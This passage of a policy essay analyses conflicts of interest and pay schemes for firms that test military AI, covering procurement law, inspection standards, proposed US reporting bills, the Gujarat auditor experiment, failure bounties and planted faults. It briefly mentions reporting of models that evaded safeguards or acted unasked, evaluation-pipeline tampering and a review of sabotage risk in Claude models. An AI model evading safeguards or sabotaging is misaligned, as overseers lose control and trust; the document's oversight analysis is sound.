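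Commerce also assured its staff that the fundamental rules of ethical conduct "remain exactly the same", but it was referring to Part 3, which covers gifts, bribes and individual officials' conflicts. Part 9 covers companies' conflicts, and the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025) announced a new version of it on 21 August 2025. Pentagon contracts follow the Department of Defense's own deviation, which may differ in detail from the older text described above, so an assessor should read it before bidding.

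The practical effect of the delay is that there is no standard disclosure clause. Contracting officers can write their own, and careful ones do. But an officer who doesn't think to ask about an assessor's shareholders or its advisory work for vendors may never learn of them.

### Other transaction agreements

These rules don't automatically apply to Scale AI's agreement with the CDAO, which covers AI products as well as testing tools. It is an other transaction agreement, which American law doesn't treat as a procurement contract, so the FAR, including subpart 9.5, doesn't govern it. The 2022 act wouldn't change this even once the council finishes its work, because Congress only told the council to revise the FAR.

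Congress allows these agreements because many technology companies would rather not sell to the Pentagon than learn to comply with the FAR. The exemption is partial. Under section 4022 of Title 10, agreements for prototypes count as procurements for the purposes of the Procurement Integrity Act, which bans people from leaking or obtaining competitors' bid information and restricts some jobs for former officials. This deals with part of the unequal-access problem but doesn't stop a company from testing its own product.

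The government's negotiator can add a conflict clause to the agreement, and a sensible negotiator would, but the duty would then exist only because both sides agreed to it. No such clause appears in the public announcements of Scale's deal, though the agreement may contain one.

Suppose an Army unit orders a language-model application from Scale and then uses the testing functions on Scale's platform to decide whether the application is good enough. If the unit had hired Scale as its evaluator under a FAR contract, a contracting officer would have had to examine the conflict of interest. Under this agreement, the unit could place both orders without a new competition, and no one has to examine the conflict unless the agreement requires it. Competitors are also less able to object, because GAO will generally consider only whether an agency was entitled to use this type of agreement, not whether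 it chose the right company.

The order could still be proper. A vendor's testing tools can be good for finding faults during development, but the unit shouldn't treat the result as a third-party assessment.

### British law protects the other suppliers

Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, requires a public buyer to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts of interest in a procurement and keep them under review. Before it publishes a tender notice, the buyer must write a conflicts assessment that sets out the conflicts it has found and what it will do about them. It must then take reasonable steps to prevent any supplier from having an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If nothing could remove a supplier's unfair advantage, the buyer must exclude that supplier.

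Procurement law's conflict rules cover people on the buyer's side, including outsiders who influence its decisions. Advai seems to fit that description when it runs the AI Model Arena. If Advai were helping a competitor in the drone-swarm contest prepare its model, the ministry would have to act. A financial interest can be indirect, so it could also matter if the government's investment fund held shares in both Advai and a competing supplier. There is no evidence of either situation.

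The Act regulates conflicts according to their effect on suppliers. If the Arena's tests were too easy, but equally easy for everyone, no supplier would have an unfair advantage and this part of the Act would require no correction. The American concept of impaired objectivity is better here, at least on paper, because it also protects the government's interest in getting an honest answer. British law is stronger in requiring the buyer to write an assessment every time, rather than leaving the depth of the inquiry to one official's judgement. However, the buyer doesn't have to publish the assessment and can exempt a contract from the Act on national security grounds.

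### Standards for inspectors and laboratories

Conflicts of interest among inspectors predate AI testing, and two international standards address most of the problem. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine something and judge whether it meets a requirement, and ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories that carry out tests and calibrations. A robustness assessment involves both kinds of work, since measuring a drone's recall on snow is laboratory work and deciding whether 62% is acceptable is closer to inspection.

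The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies by independence. Type A bodies are fully independent and may not design, make, supply, buy, own, use or maintain the kind of item they inspect. A Type B body, such as a ministry's own test centre, is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. Type C bodies may inspect for outsiders even if their organisation makes or supplies similar items, provided they keep inspection separate from that work. A company that both tests and sells AI could at best qualify as Type C. Advai might struggle to qualify as Type A for systems similar to those it retrains.

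A buyer could easily use these labels in a tender. Asking for "a Type A body" excludes more conflicts than a page of general language about integrity. The standard also forbids an inspection body from paying its inspectors in a way that influences the results, so anyone who wants to pay assessors for the failures they find will have to consider this rule.

ISO/IEC 17025 has no such categories, but it requires a laboratory to keep identifying risks to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, finances and contracts, and to remove or minimise them. Another of its requirements would help with the movable pass mark. If a customer wants a pass or fail verdict, the laboratory must define in advance the specification and the rule for reaching the verdict, including how the rule treats measurement uncertainty. An assessor who followed this properly couldn't wait for the snow result before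 deciding that all five conditions should count together.

Neither standard stops the company under assessment from choosing and paying its assessor. Manufacturers routinely pay accredited laboratories. Accreditation is useful because it means an outside body has checked the laboratory's competence and procedures, but it doesn't stop a vendor from shopping for a favourable report.

### Britain's plans for accrediting AI assessors

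In its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government considered whether to certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes that assessors use, or accredit whole firms. It preferred to start with individuals. The other two options require agreed technical standards to check a process or firm against, and those standards are unfinished for much of AI.

The consortium has made slow progress since it began work in June 2026, and there is no register yet. Registering individuals has a weakness for a ministry that wants to control conflicts of interest, because a well-certified tester may work for a badly conflicted firm. The tester rarely decides whether the firm also sells repairs or takes money from a vendor's parent company.

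### Proposals for auditors of frontier AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent plan, though it concerns civilian companies. It proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of the leading AI developers. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between the industry and audit work, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call urgently for research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

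They want governments to make such audits part of procurement, with particularly strong requirements for defence. Several contributors work at organisations that already assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain from this. That isn't a reason to dismiss the plan, which would also put their employers under the supervision of an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

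The model for that supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. The same reform limits what else an accounting firm can sell to a listed company it audits, and American rules also bar the audit team from owning shares in the client. Both restrictions would suit AI assessors. Limiting other services would make a consultancy choose between advising a vendor and assessing it. A ban on owning shares would have to cover the firm as well as the lead auditor, or it would not apply to cases like Noblis, whose investment arm owns part of an AI company.

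Cooling-off periods are harder to apply to military AI. Few people can attack a model well, and many of them learned how by working for a developer. A two-year wait might leave a small assessor with nobody to do the work. Disclosure is much less burdensome, but oddly, no standard clause requires it yet.

Under another part of the proposal, findings would carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions were no longer met. A ministry could already write this into a drone contract, so that retraining the model or fitting a new camera would cancel the old pass.

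### The assessment framework in the 2026 defence act

Conflict rules matter only if somebody assesses the system. Congress addressed the assessment of the Pentagon's AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets military policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the act has a separate subtitle on AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. Many are meant to speed up adoption, but one requires a standardised framework for assessing the models the Pentagon already uses, with guidelines for buying future ones.

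That provision, section 1533, gave the department until 1 June 2026 to set up a team under the CDAO, until 1 June 2027 to produce the framework, and until the start of 2028 to assess its major AI systems. The framework was not yet due in December 2026, and the department doesn't appear to have published a draft. For now, commercial assessors have no department-wide standard to test against other than the existing manuals.

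Congress's choice of the CDAO to write the assessment criteria is understandable because the office has the expertise, but it is also the department's main advocate for AI.

### A reporting programme for AI failures

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a single system for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the defence department, from development and testing to field use. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the defence secretary run it. Brown's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls it the first programme of its kind.

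The definitions are broad. Incidents include near misses and events in which an AI system does unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or "materially degrades mission performance" in realistic conditions. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could materially affect a mission. The invented drone's failure to detect trucks on snow in a realistic exercise would count as an incident, and its weakness against printed patterns would count as a vulnerability.

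A designated official would sort each report by whether it needed a department-wide, programme-level or local response. For the most serious reports, the secretary would have to require a written plan to correct the problem, and someone would have to confirm that the fixes were in place before the system continued operating. The programme would also need a way to obtain logs and model data quickly. Congress would receive an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary.

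At present, an assessor who finds a problem normally reports it to the client, which may be the programme office that wants the system. Section 1501 would let contractors and subcontractors at any level, including assessors, report in good faith to an official outside that office. The department could not punish them for it through their contracts.

The protection is limited in two ways. It applies only where the report "alone" is the reason for the punishment, and a programme office that doesn't renew an assessor's contract will rarely write down why. It also restrains only the department, so a testing firm working as a subcontractor to the vendor could still lose the vendor's business for making a report. Another law already protects contractors' employees from reprisals by their employers for reporting serious dangers, but it doesn't protect a firm from losing future contracts.

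The text also doesn't require a report to name the firm that tested the failed system. Including the name would take almost no effort. After a few years, the department could see which firms had most often passed systems that later failed, which would raise the low chance of tracing a bad verdict in military AI to the firm that gave it.

Section 1512 of the subcommittee's draft would also set a target of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The process would include security testing and attacks on the model, but 30 days is short for anything like the assessment described earlier, so the reporting programme would probably catch faults that a longer test might have found.

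### Did it survive?

The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the fiscal 2027 act by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the two chambers, since it refers to a joint explanatory statement. It is not yet clear whether this version includes the AI reporting programme.

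The section number won't settle the matter, because provisions can be renumbered during revision. A register of test sites, including commercial ones, was section 213 in May and section 217 in December. Provisions can also be weakened. A section that would have let a senior official certify research budgets was headed "Budget review and certification" in the spring and "Budget review and guidance" by December.

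The House of Representatives text has an encouraging new heading, Section 212, on the Pentagon's operational test office and the "availability of annual reports". It looks like a response to the removal of the office's old reports from public view in July, but the heading alone doesn't show who would get to read the reports.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed requiring AI companies to report problems themselves. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the defence department, subject to some further conditions. The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

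These companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also describe their security practices, who can reach the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. At least every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate and complete.

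The 90-day rule suits AI much better than CMMC's three-year certificates would, because a model can change several times in a quarter. But under the rule the company issues the certificate itself, and no outside assessor checks it.

Gillibrand had introduced a wider bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), with the same two deadlines. It has no $100 million threshold and covers anyone who develops or provides a frontier model to the department. A company would have to report tampering with an "evaluation pipeline" within 72 hours of discovering it, including when its own staff were responsible. The department would pass each report to several offices besides the contracting officer, including the CDAO and the National Security Agency's AI security centre, and would notify Congress within a week. This wide distribution would make it hard for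 one programme office to suppress a report.

The June bill also defines more firmly when the seven days begin. They start when the company discovers behaviour that official guidance lists, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. In Vincent's account of the October bill, they start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company with good lawyers could delay the start by taking longer to conclude that it is.

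Neither bill is aimed at assessors. The June version lists evaluation among the kinds of work a contract may involve, but it requires reports only from companies that develop or provide frontier models, not from firms that only test them. The October threshold would exclude small testers anyway. Scale could be covered if the regulations count its agreement's $500 million ceiling rather than the orders placed so far. Neither bill would cover an ordinary camera model in a cheap drone.

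The October bill's prospects are uncertain. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described a provision in the annual defence act that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats, so the senators may be trying to attach their idea to that act. A June amendment in the House of Representatives (2026) proposed only voluntary guidance for contractors on the same subject. Neither appears to have become law by early December.

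### The conflicts that get through

Existing procurement rules are best at stopping one company from taking unfair advantage of another, and are much weaker when everyone involved in the purchase would be happy for the AI system to be certified.

| Conflict | US contract under the FAR | Other transaction agreement | UK Procurement Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor judges its own or a rival's product | Caught, but open to waiver | Only if the agreement covers it | Caught if it could distort a competition |
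| Assessor designs a test, then competes under it | Caught, but open to waiver | Only if the agreement covers it | Caught |
| Assessor exploits rivals' secrets | Caught | Partly, through the ban on obtaining bid information | Caught |
| Assessor wants the same client to hire it again | Probably missed | Missed | Probably missed |
| Programme office wants its system to pass | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless it favours one supplier |
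| Vendor shops for a private assessment | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The American definition of a conflict of interest depends on a contractor's other activities and relationships. It doesn't cover the hope of more work from a satisfied client, because all contractors have that hope and would be disqualified. It also doesn't cover the programme office's wish for the drone to arrive on time, because the office isn't a contractor. For major weapons, the law on operational testing partly fills this gap by keeping the system's developers out of the evaluation, but much AI is acquired as software or through faster routes.

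Only one of the American laws, the False Claims Act, pays people for reporting wrongdoing. A person who exposes fraud against the government by suing on its behalf can usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. If an assessor billed $2 million for tests it never ran, the government could recover up to three times that amount, and from the full $6 million the employee who sued might receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million.

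However, the payment is only for exposing fraud, so an assessor who finds that a drone can't detect trucks on snow gets just the agreed fee. Section 1501 would have protected that assessor from some kinds of punishment, and the two Senate bills would punish vendors for silence, but none of the three includes a payment for finding the fault.

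## Contracts that reward finding failures

In most audit markets, the company being inspected hires the inspector, who earns nothing extra for accuracy. The best evidence that different terms would help comes from a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers and the state regulator changed how auditors got work and how they were paid.

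### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have their air and water pollution audited every year. Each factory in this study chose and paid a private auditor. In theory, an auditor who cheated could lose its licence. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

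The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules, assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

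Under the old rules, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles from boiler chimneys exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest firms.

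The factories also polluted less, but the average drop was a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator used its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, mainly against factories far over the limit, and those were the ones that cleaned up. A ministry that tests honestly but cancels only the very worst systems should expect vendors to improve mainly those systems.

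Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as one package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. There is weaker evidence for two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as accuracy pay began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked became more accurate even at factories under the old rules. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, which seems right. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing more work, and if factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable however often someone rechecks the readings.

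Gujarat kept only part of the package. Its regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, after a court agreed. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the researchers' network, J-PAL, presented double-checking as part of the new rules. But 3ie, which supported the study, reported in its brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the on-site rechecks had still not begun four years later. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. By the researchers' own reasoning, the lack of rechecks leaves auditors with much less incentive to be accurate.

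An 80% improvement is unlikely in defence. A verdict on robustness depends on which conditions and pass mark the assessor chose, so it doesn't have a single right answer as a pollution reading does. A programme office also badly wants its drone to pass, whereas Gujarat's regulator had no stake in any particular factory passing. And one of the largest changes is already in place in most of the known defence contracts, because the ministry pays the assessor. But the finding that the same firm will report different things under different terms probably does apply to defence.

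### Assigning assessors centrally

Under central assignment, an office with no stake in the programme picks the assessor, ideally at random from a list of qualified firms. It pays a flat fee for a complete report, whether the system passes or fails. If one of five equally sized firms is lenient, random assignment gives that firm about a fifth of the work, whereas it might get nearly all the work if vendors or programme offices could choose and learned that it was lenient.

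A vendor could still get a favourable verdict by promising the assessor advisory work later. A programme office could get one in a less obviously improper way, for example by removing snow from the operating conditions before the assessment begins. The assigning office therefore needs to approve the conditions and the pass mark as well as the firm. A flat fee also doesn't reward hard work, a weakness that economists have found in upfront fees for credit ratings too.

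The shortage of assessors is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of the most advanced AI models. METR has perhaps 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Few of these people test drone cameras, and even fewer will have the security clearance. Choosing at random among three firms doesn't offer much protection if two of them hope to work for the vendor.

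Better pay might attract more assessors. In Gujarat, where the new fee covered the work and a small profit, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, though all of them already had licences. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to fund assessors without the company under assessment paying them directly, including insurers and an industry levy, but don't recommend one. Insurers would have a strong reason to be accurate because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. However, armed forces usually bear their own losses, so a levy looks more practical for them. A 1% levy on a £100 million AI programme would raise £1 million, enough for about 66 weeks of testing at £15,000 a week.

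### Repeat tests by a second team

A central office could also pay another team to repeat a random share of assessments, and tie part of the original assessor's fee to how well the results agree. If the office rechecks 20% of reports, the chance that it rechecks at least one slanted report rises from 20% for an assessor who slants one to 89% for an assessor who slants ten.

The contract has to allow for chance differences between test results. If the drone's true detection rate for vehicles on snow is 62%, and two honest teams each test it on a different 100 vehicles, their results will differ by at least 13 or 14 points about one time in twenty. Docking an assessor's pay for a gap of that size would be unfair. A run of reports that all err in the vendor's favour is much better evidence of bias.

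Two commercial teams that regularly check each other could tacitly agree to be lenient, and a rival that wants the work may be too harsh. Gujarat avoided both problems by using colleges that couldn't compete for those audits, although the researchers warned that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors. A government laboratory could do the same job in defence, provided it doesn't see the first verdict. The recheck needn't delay the drone, because the recheck is mainly a test of the assessor and can run while soldiers are learning to fly the drone.

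### Failure bounties

Agreement between two teams won't help if both stopped searching too early. A failure bounty, a payment for each valid failure that an assessor finds, gives them a reason to continue. Suppose an assessor has finished the agreed tests and could search for another week. That week costs £15,000 and has a 20% chance of turning up a severe failure. Under a flat fee the assessor simply loses £15,000. With a bounty of b, the search pays on average if

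0.20 × b > £15,000, so b > £75,000

The obvious failures usually turn up first, and the bounty needed to justify another week rises as they run out:

| Chance of finding a severe failure in the week | Bounty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 20% | £75,000 |
| 10% | £150,000 |
| 5% | £300,000 |
| 2% | £750,000 |

The bounty's size therefore determines when a profit-seeking assessor stops testing. A ministry should base it on what the failure would cost in service. If recalling and refitting the drones would cost £2 million, even a week of testing with a 5% chance of finding the fault is worth £100,000 on average.

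A small firm may run out of money before its bounties cover its costs. If it has a 20% chance of finding a failure each week, it has a 41% chance of finding nothing in four weeks. By then it would have spent £60,000, about two-fifths of the cash Advai held in 2025. The ministry could pay half of each week's cost and halve the bounty, which would leave the expected cost the same but greatly reduce the firm's risk.

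Assessors can game a bounty by reporting trivial failures, or by reporting the same failure many times, for example with forty photographs of trucks in the same shadow. The usual safeguard is to pay once per underlying cause, and only for failures that exceed a stated severity and that someone else can reproduce. An assessor might also find a fault during the paid tests and save it for the bounty period, so the bounty should apply from the first day. A vendor could also collude with the assessor by leaving in a fault that is easy to fix, tipping off the assessor and sharing the money. Charging the vendor for part of each bounty would discourage this, but the vendor would then dispute every finding.

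Bounties also give assessors a reason to exaggerate the failures they find. ISO/IEC 17020 bans paying inspectors in ways that influence results. Paying the bounty to the firm instead might satisfy the wording of that ban, but would hardly serve its purpose. It would be safer for one firm to earn the bounties and another, paid a flat fee, to weigh the evidence and write the verdict.

Somebody must also define what counts as a failure. In a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, described on the website of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, participants looked for flaws that weren't disclosed in a language model's model card. One claim on the card, for example, was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions. Under the same rule, a tester who showed that the drone missed trucks on snow would earn nothing if the vendor had already disclosed the 62% figure, but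 would be paid if the vendor had claimed 86%. This would give vendors a reason to admit weaknesses early. They might admit so many that nothing counts as a failure, but that could put off the buyer, who would also read the card.

### What the Pentagon's bounties found

The Pentagon has paid outsiders to find security holes in its computer systems since 2016, under the name Hack the Pentagon. The CDAO directs researchers to outside companies such as Bugcrowd, HackerOne and Synack instead of dealing with them itself. Some contests have been short. *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge* (Paganini, 2022) describes one that lasted a week in July 2022. The CDAO has also tried a continuous bounty with invited researchers, which suits AI better because retraining can introduce faults after a short contest ends.

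In early 2024 the department ran a month-long bounty for bias in AI with a prize fund of $24,000, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Researchers questioned an open-source chatbot about plausible military uses and reported answers that were unfair to legally protected groups. The winner, securingdev, writes in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias* that the first 35 people with five valid findings each advanced to the prize round, where most of the money went to the top three. If all 35 places filled, participants produced at least 175 valid findings to qualify.

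The winner submitted 150 findings, so even the entire fund would have paid only $160 for each. The contest was a bargain for its organisers, but a firm couldn't cover its salaries at that rate. The whole fund was well below the £75,000 that would justify one more week of professional searching in the example above. The winner had a job at GitHub and seems to have enjoyed the challenge, so the prize didn't have to cover the cost of the work.

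Judging the findings was harder than collecting them. securingdev, the winner, complains that the judges dismissed biased answers because the chatbot had hedged with words like "likely". They also rejected about a dozen findings they had already accepted, after securingdev asked them to correct the priority. In some cases the client, presumably the Pentagon, decided that an answer wasn't biased and gave no explanation. This is one participant's account, but the winner had less reason than the other participants to be bitter, and praises the organisers for attempting the first contest of its kind.

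Judging the findings was also hard. The winner's evidence of bias was that the chatbot chose the same three of five candidates ten times in a row, but an unbiased chatbot would do the same if it always gave the same answer to the same question. A better test is to swap the candidates' names or sexes and see whether the choice changes. Assessors need to know before they start what proof the judges will accept. The judges also shouldn't work for the body that pays, because that body saves money and avoids embarrassment each time it rejects a finding.

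A later pilot in military medicine tested language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports that more than 200 people, including clinicians, compared three models and produced over 800 findings. It contrasts the pilot with the earlier bounty, and this suggests that participants weren't paid per finding. People who may have to use a system, or be treated with its help, have their own reasons to look for faults.

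The total of 800 is not a count of confirmed failures, because Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them "potential vulnerabilities and biases". An official told DefenseScoop (2025) that some involved demographic bias, but the department wouldn't share much more. Outsiders can't judge how good the search was without knowing how many of the findings were duplicates or how many could have harmed a patient.

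### Planting faults to test the search

One way to find out is to hide known faults in the system, called seeded defects, and see how many the assessor finds. Suppose an independent team plants 20 faults in a copy of the drone's software. The assessor knows that the copy contains planted faults, but not what they are, and finds 12 of them along with 9 real ones. The assessor's catch rate is 12 / 20, or 60%. If real faults are equally hard to find, then

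Real faults ≈ 9 / 0.60 = 15

and about 6 of them are still in the drone.

This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between 11 and 25. A bigger concern is the assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. People plant the faults they can think of, and assessors probably think of the same ones, so planted faults may be easier to find. If the assessor catches only 30% of real faults, there are about 30 in total and 21 remain undetected.

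Planting a fault in ordinary software can be as simple as changing a line of code. A learned model has no such line, so the team might retrain a copy on doctored images until it ignores trucks with a white stripe. The retraining could accidentally damage something else, which would then look like a real fault. For a planning agent, the team could give the unaltered model week-old fuel figures. In either case, somebody has to make sure the sabotaged copy is never issued to soldiers.

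Planted faults deal well with the main weakness of flat fees, which is that assessors get paid even if they do nothing. The ministry could withhold part of the fee from any assessor who finds fewer than 12 of the 20 planted faults. An assessor who searched lightly, with a 30% chance of finding each fault, would reach 12 only about once in 200 assessments. If the contract also includes bounties, planted and real faults should earn the same amount, or the assessor will concentrate on whichever pays more.

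The scheme fails if the team that plants the faults leaks the list, or if assessors learn the team's habits. An assessor who has seen three white stripes will look for a fourth instead of real faults. The ministry therefore needs to change the team, or at least the type of fault, regularly.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract of this kind, in which the employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. They thought rechecks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. A stored AI model doesn't change until someone retrains it, so the case for planting faults is stronger for AI models.

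### Fees that depend on later performance

A ministry could also withhold part of the fee until it has seen the system at work. In the simplest version, it pays the balance if the drone performs at least as well as the report predicted. An assessor could game this by predicting terrible performance, which the drone would easily beat, so the ministry has to reduce the payment for unjustifiably pessimistic predictions as well as overly favourable ones.

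Statisticians have a rule that does this, known as the Brier score. Suppose the assessor states a probability p that the drone will find at least 85% of vehicles in a winter exercise. The ministry deducts

£40,000 × (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the drone succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. If the assessor privately believes the chance is 30%, the expected deductions are as follows:

| Probability stated in the report | Expected deduction |
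|---|---|
| 90% | £22,800 |
| 30% | £8,400 |
| 0% | £12,000 |

An honest answer costs the assessor least, but a flattering one costs only £14,400 more. An assessor who expects flattery to bring in £50,000 of extra work will therefore still flatter. The ministry would have to put about £140,000 of the fee at risk to outweigh that gain.

The practical problem is the delay before an assessment can be checked. Gujarat's auditors worked under a similar rule, but the colleges typically repeated their readings within two weeks. A drone may not fly in snow for eight months, and by then the vendor may have retrained it twice. Combat records are also a poor basis for payment because they don't show the trucks the drone missed. An exercise with a known number of targets, run on the version the assessor tested, would be fairer. No published contract for military AI appears to pay assessors this way.

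### Why a vendor would admit a fault

Vendors often know about faults before any assessor does, and are usually better off keeping quiet. A vendor gains by reporting a fault only if

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × penalty for concealment

Suppose reporting a fault would cost the vendor £400,000 in repairs and late payments, and the ministry has a 25% chance of discovering the fault on its own. To make hiding the fault more expensive than reporting it, the penalty must exceed £1.6 million, which might bankrupt a small company. If the ministry covers £300,000 of the cost by funding repair time, a penalty just above £400,000 is enough. Reducing the vendor's cost of reporting will often work better than threatening a penalty that the ministry could never impose.

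A contract could give the vendor ten days to report a fault after discovering it. A vendor that did so would get a funded repair period and keep its place in the competition during the repair. A vendor that hid the fault would pay for the repair and the retest, and could lose its place. Contracts can include these terms without the reporting laws that Congress has been considering. Some vendors would exploit the funding by delivering sloppy work and then reporting the faults, so it shouldn't cover faults that the vendor knew about at delivery. Emails and test logs can help show what the vendor knew, if the contract gives the ministry access to them.

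If the vendor must buy a full assessment after every fix, it will put off fixing small faults, much as the Cyber AB says contractors put off improving their networks under CMMC. The ministry could pay for the retest when the vendor promptly reported the fault. Each of these retests should include a sample of the old tests.

The programme office may lose even more than the vendor from an early report, because its staff have to explain the delay. A central repair fund would at least keep the cost out of the office's own budget, and the ministry could include one round of repairs in every schedule so that it doesn't count as a delay. An office might try to charge ordinary overruns to the fund, so each claim should require a failure report from the assessor. The official who accepts a system with unresolved failures should also have to sign a list of them, since this costs nothing and people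 read more carefully when they have to sign.

Officials also respond to signals from their leaders. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues that halving the Pentagon's test office signals much faster adoption of AI without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s. Programme office staff who draw the same conclusion won't expect thanks for reporting a failure, whatever the contract's terms.

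### The right to publish

An assessor who finds a failure may not be free to tell anyone except the client. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators of the leading AI models usually work under individually negotiated contracts, which often limit what they can disclose. Evaluators also need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gives them a reason to soften their conclusions even if nobody asks them to.

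Brundage and colleagues describe how two of the largest developers have asked outsiders to review their risk assessments. Anthropic asked METR to comment on a report about the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models, and METR reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. OpenAI asked outside organisations to criticise its risk assessment for its gpt-oss model, and showed them earlier drafts. Both arrangements gave outsiders access to unpublished information, but such access does not necessarily include the freedom to publish what they learn from it.

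A developer's right to redact can also weaken an evaluator's right to publish. If the developer removes the best evidence from a report because it could help competitors, the reason may be fair, but readers have to trust the conclusion without seeing what supports it. It helps if the evaluator can comment on the redactions, as METR did in one case after reading the full version of a safety document. Delays matter too, since a report is much less useful after the model's replacement has come out.

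Publication can improve official tests as well. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the American standards agency tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. The agency began measuring them after outside researchers published an audit, and it found that the systems could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Assessors also must be free to speak up when a company uses a good result to distract from other problems. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate" by a civil liberties group's method, but that claim did not address the legal challenges over how it had collected people's faces.

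A ministry can't publish a test report that shows how to hide a truck from its drones, but the contract could entitle the assessor to send the full report to a central office and to the units that will use the drone. The vendor and the programme office would have two weeks to correct factual errors but no right to edit the conclusions. The public could learn who tested which version, when, and whether it passed, with more detail released once the vendor had fixed the weakness. The assessor should still keep some test images secret from the vendor.

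### The CSIS proposals

Britain may soon have a contract that could include such terms. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (September 2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a separate commercial route for assurance. The Ministry of Defence would buy testing, validation and monitoring directly from accredited third parties, separately from the AI system they assess. The Defence AI Centre would specify the work and act as the technical buyer.

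This would stop the vendor from controlling the assessor's fee, a clear improvement on letting suppliers commission their own evidence. However, the brief doesn't specify who picks the assessor for each system. If programme offices can pick any firm on the accredited list, they can pick the most lenient one. The Defence AI Centre would be better suited to making the choice, but part of its purpose is to get the armed forces to use more AI.

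CSIS also wants the centre to publish the minimum assurance required at each of the ministry's five risk levels. That would give assessors a firmer standard to test against. To enlarge the pool of assessors, CSIS suggests adding a defence qualification to civilian certification, as the ministry already does with a basic cybersecurity certificate. The idea is sensible, but the civilian scheme for AI assessors doesn't exist yet.

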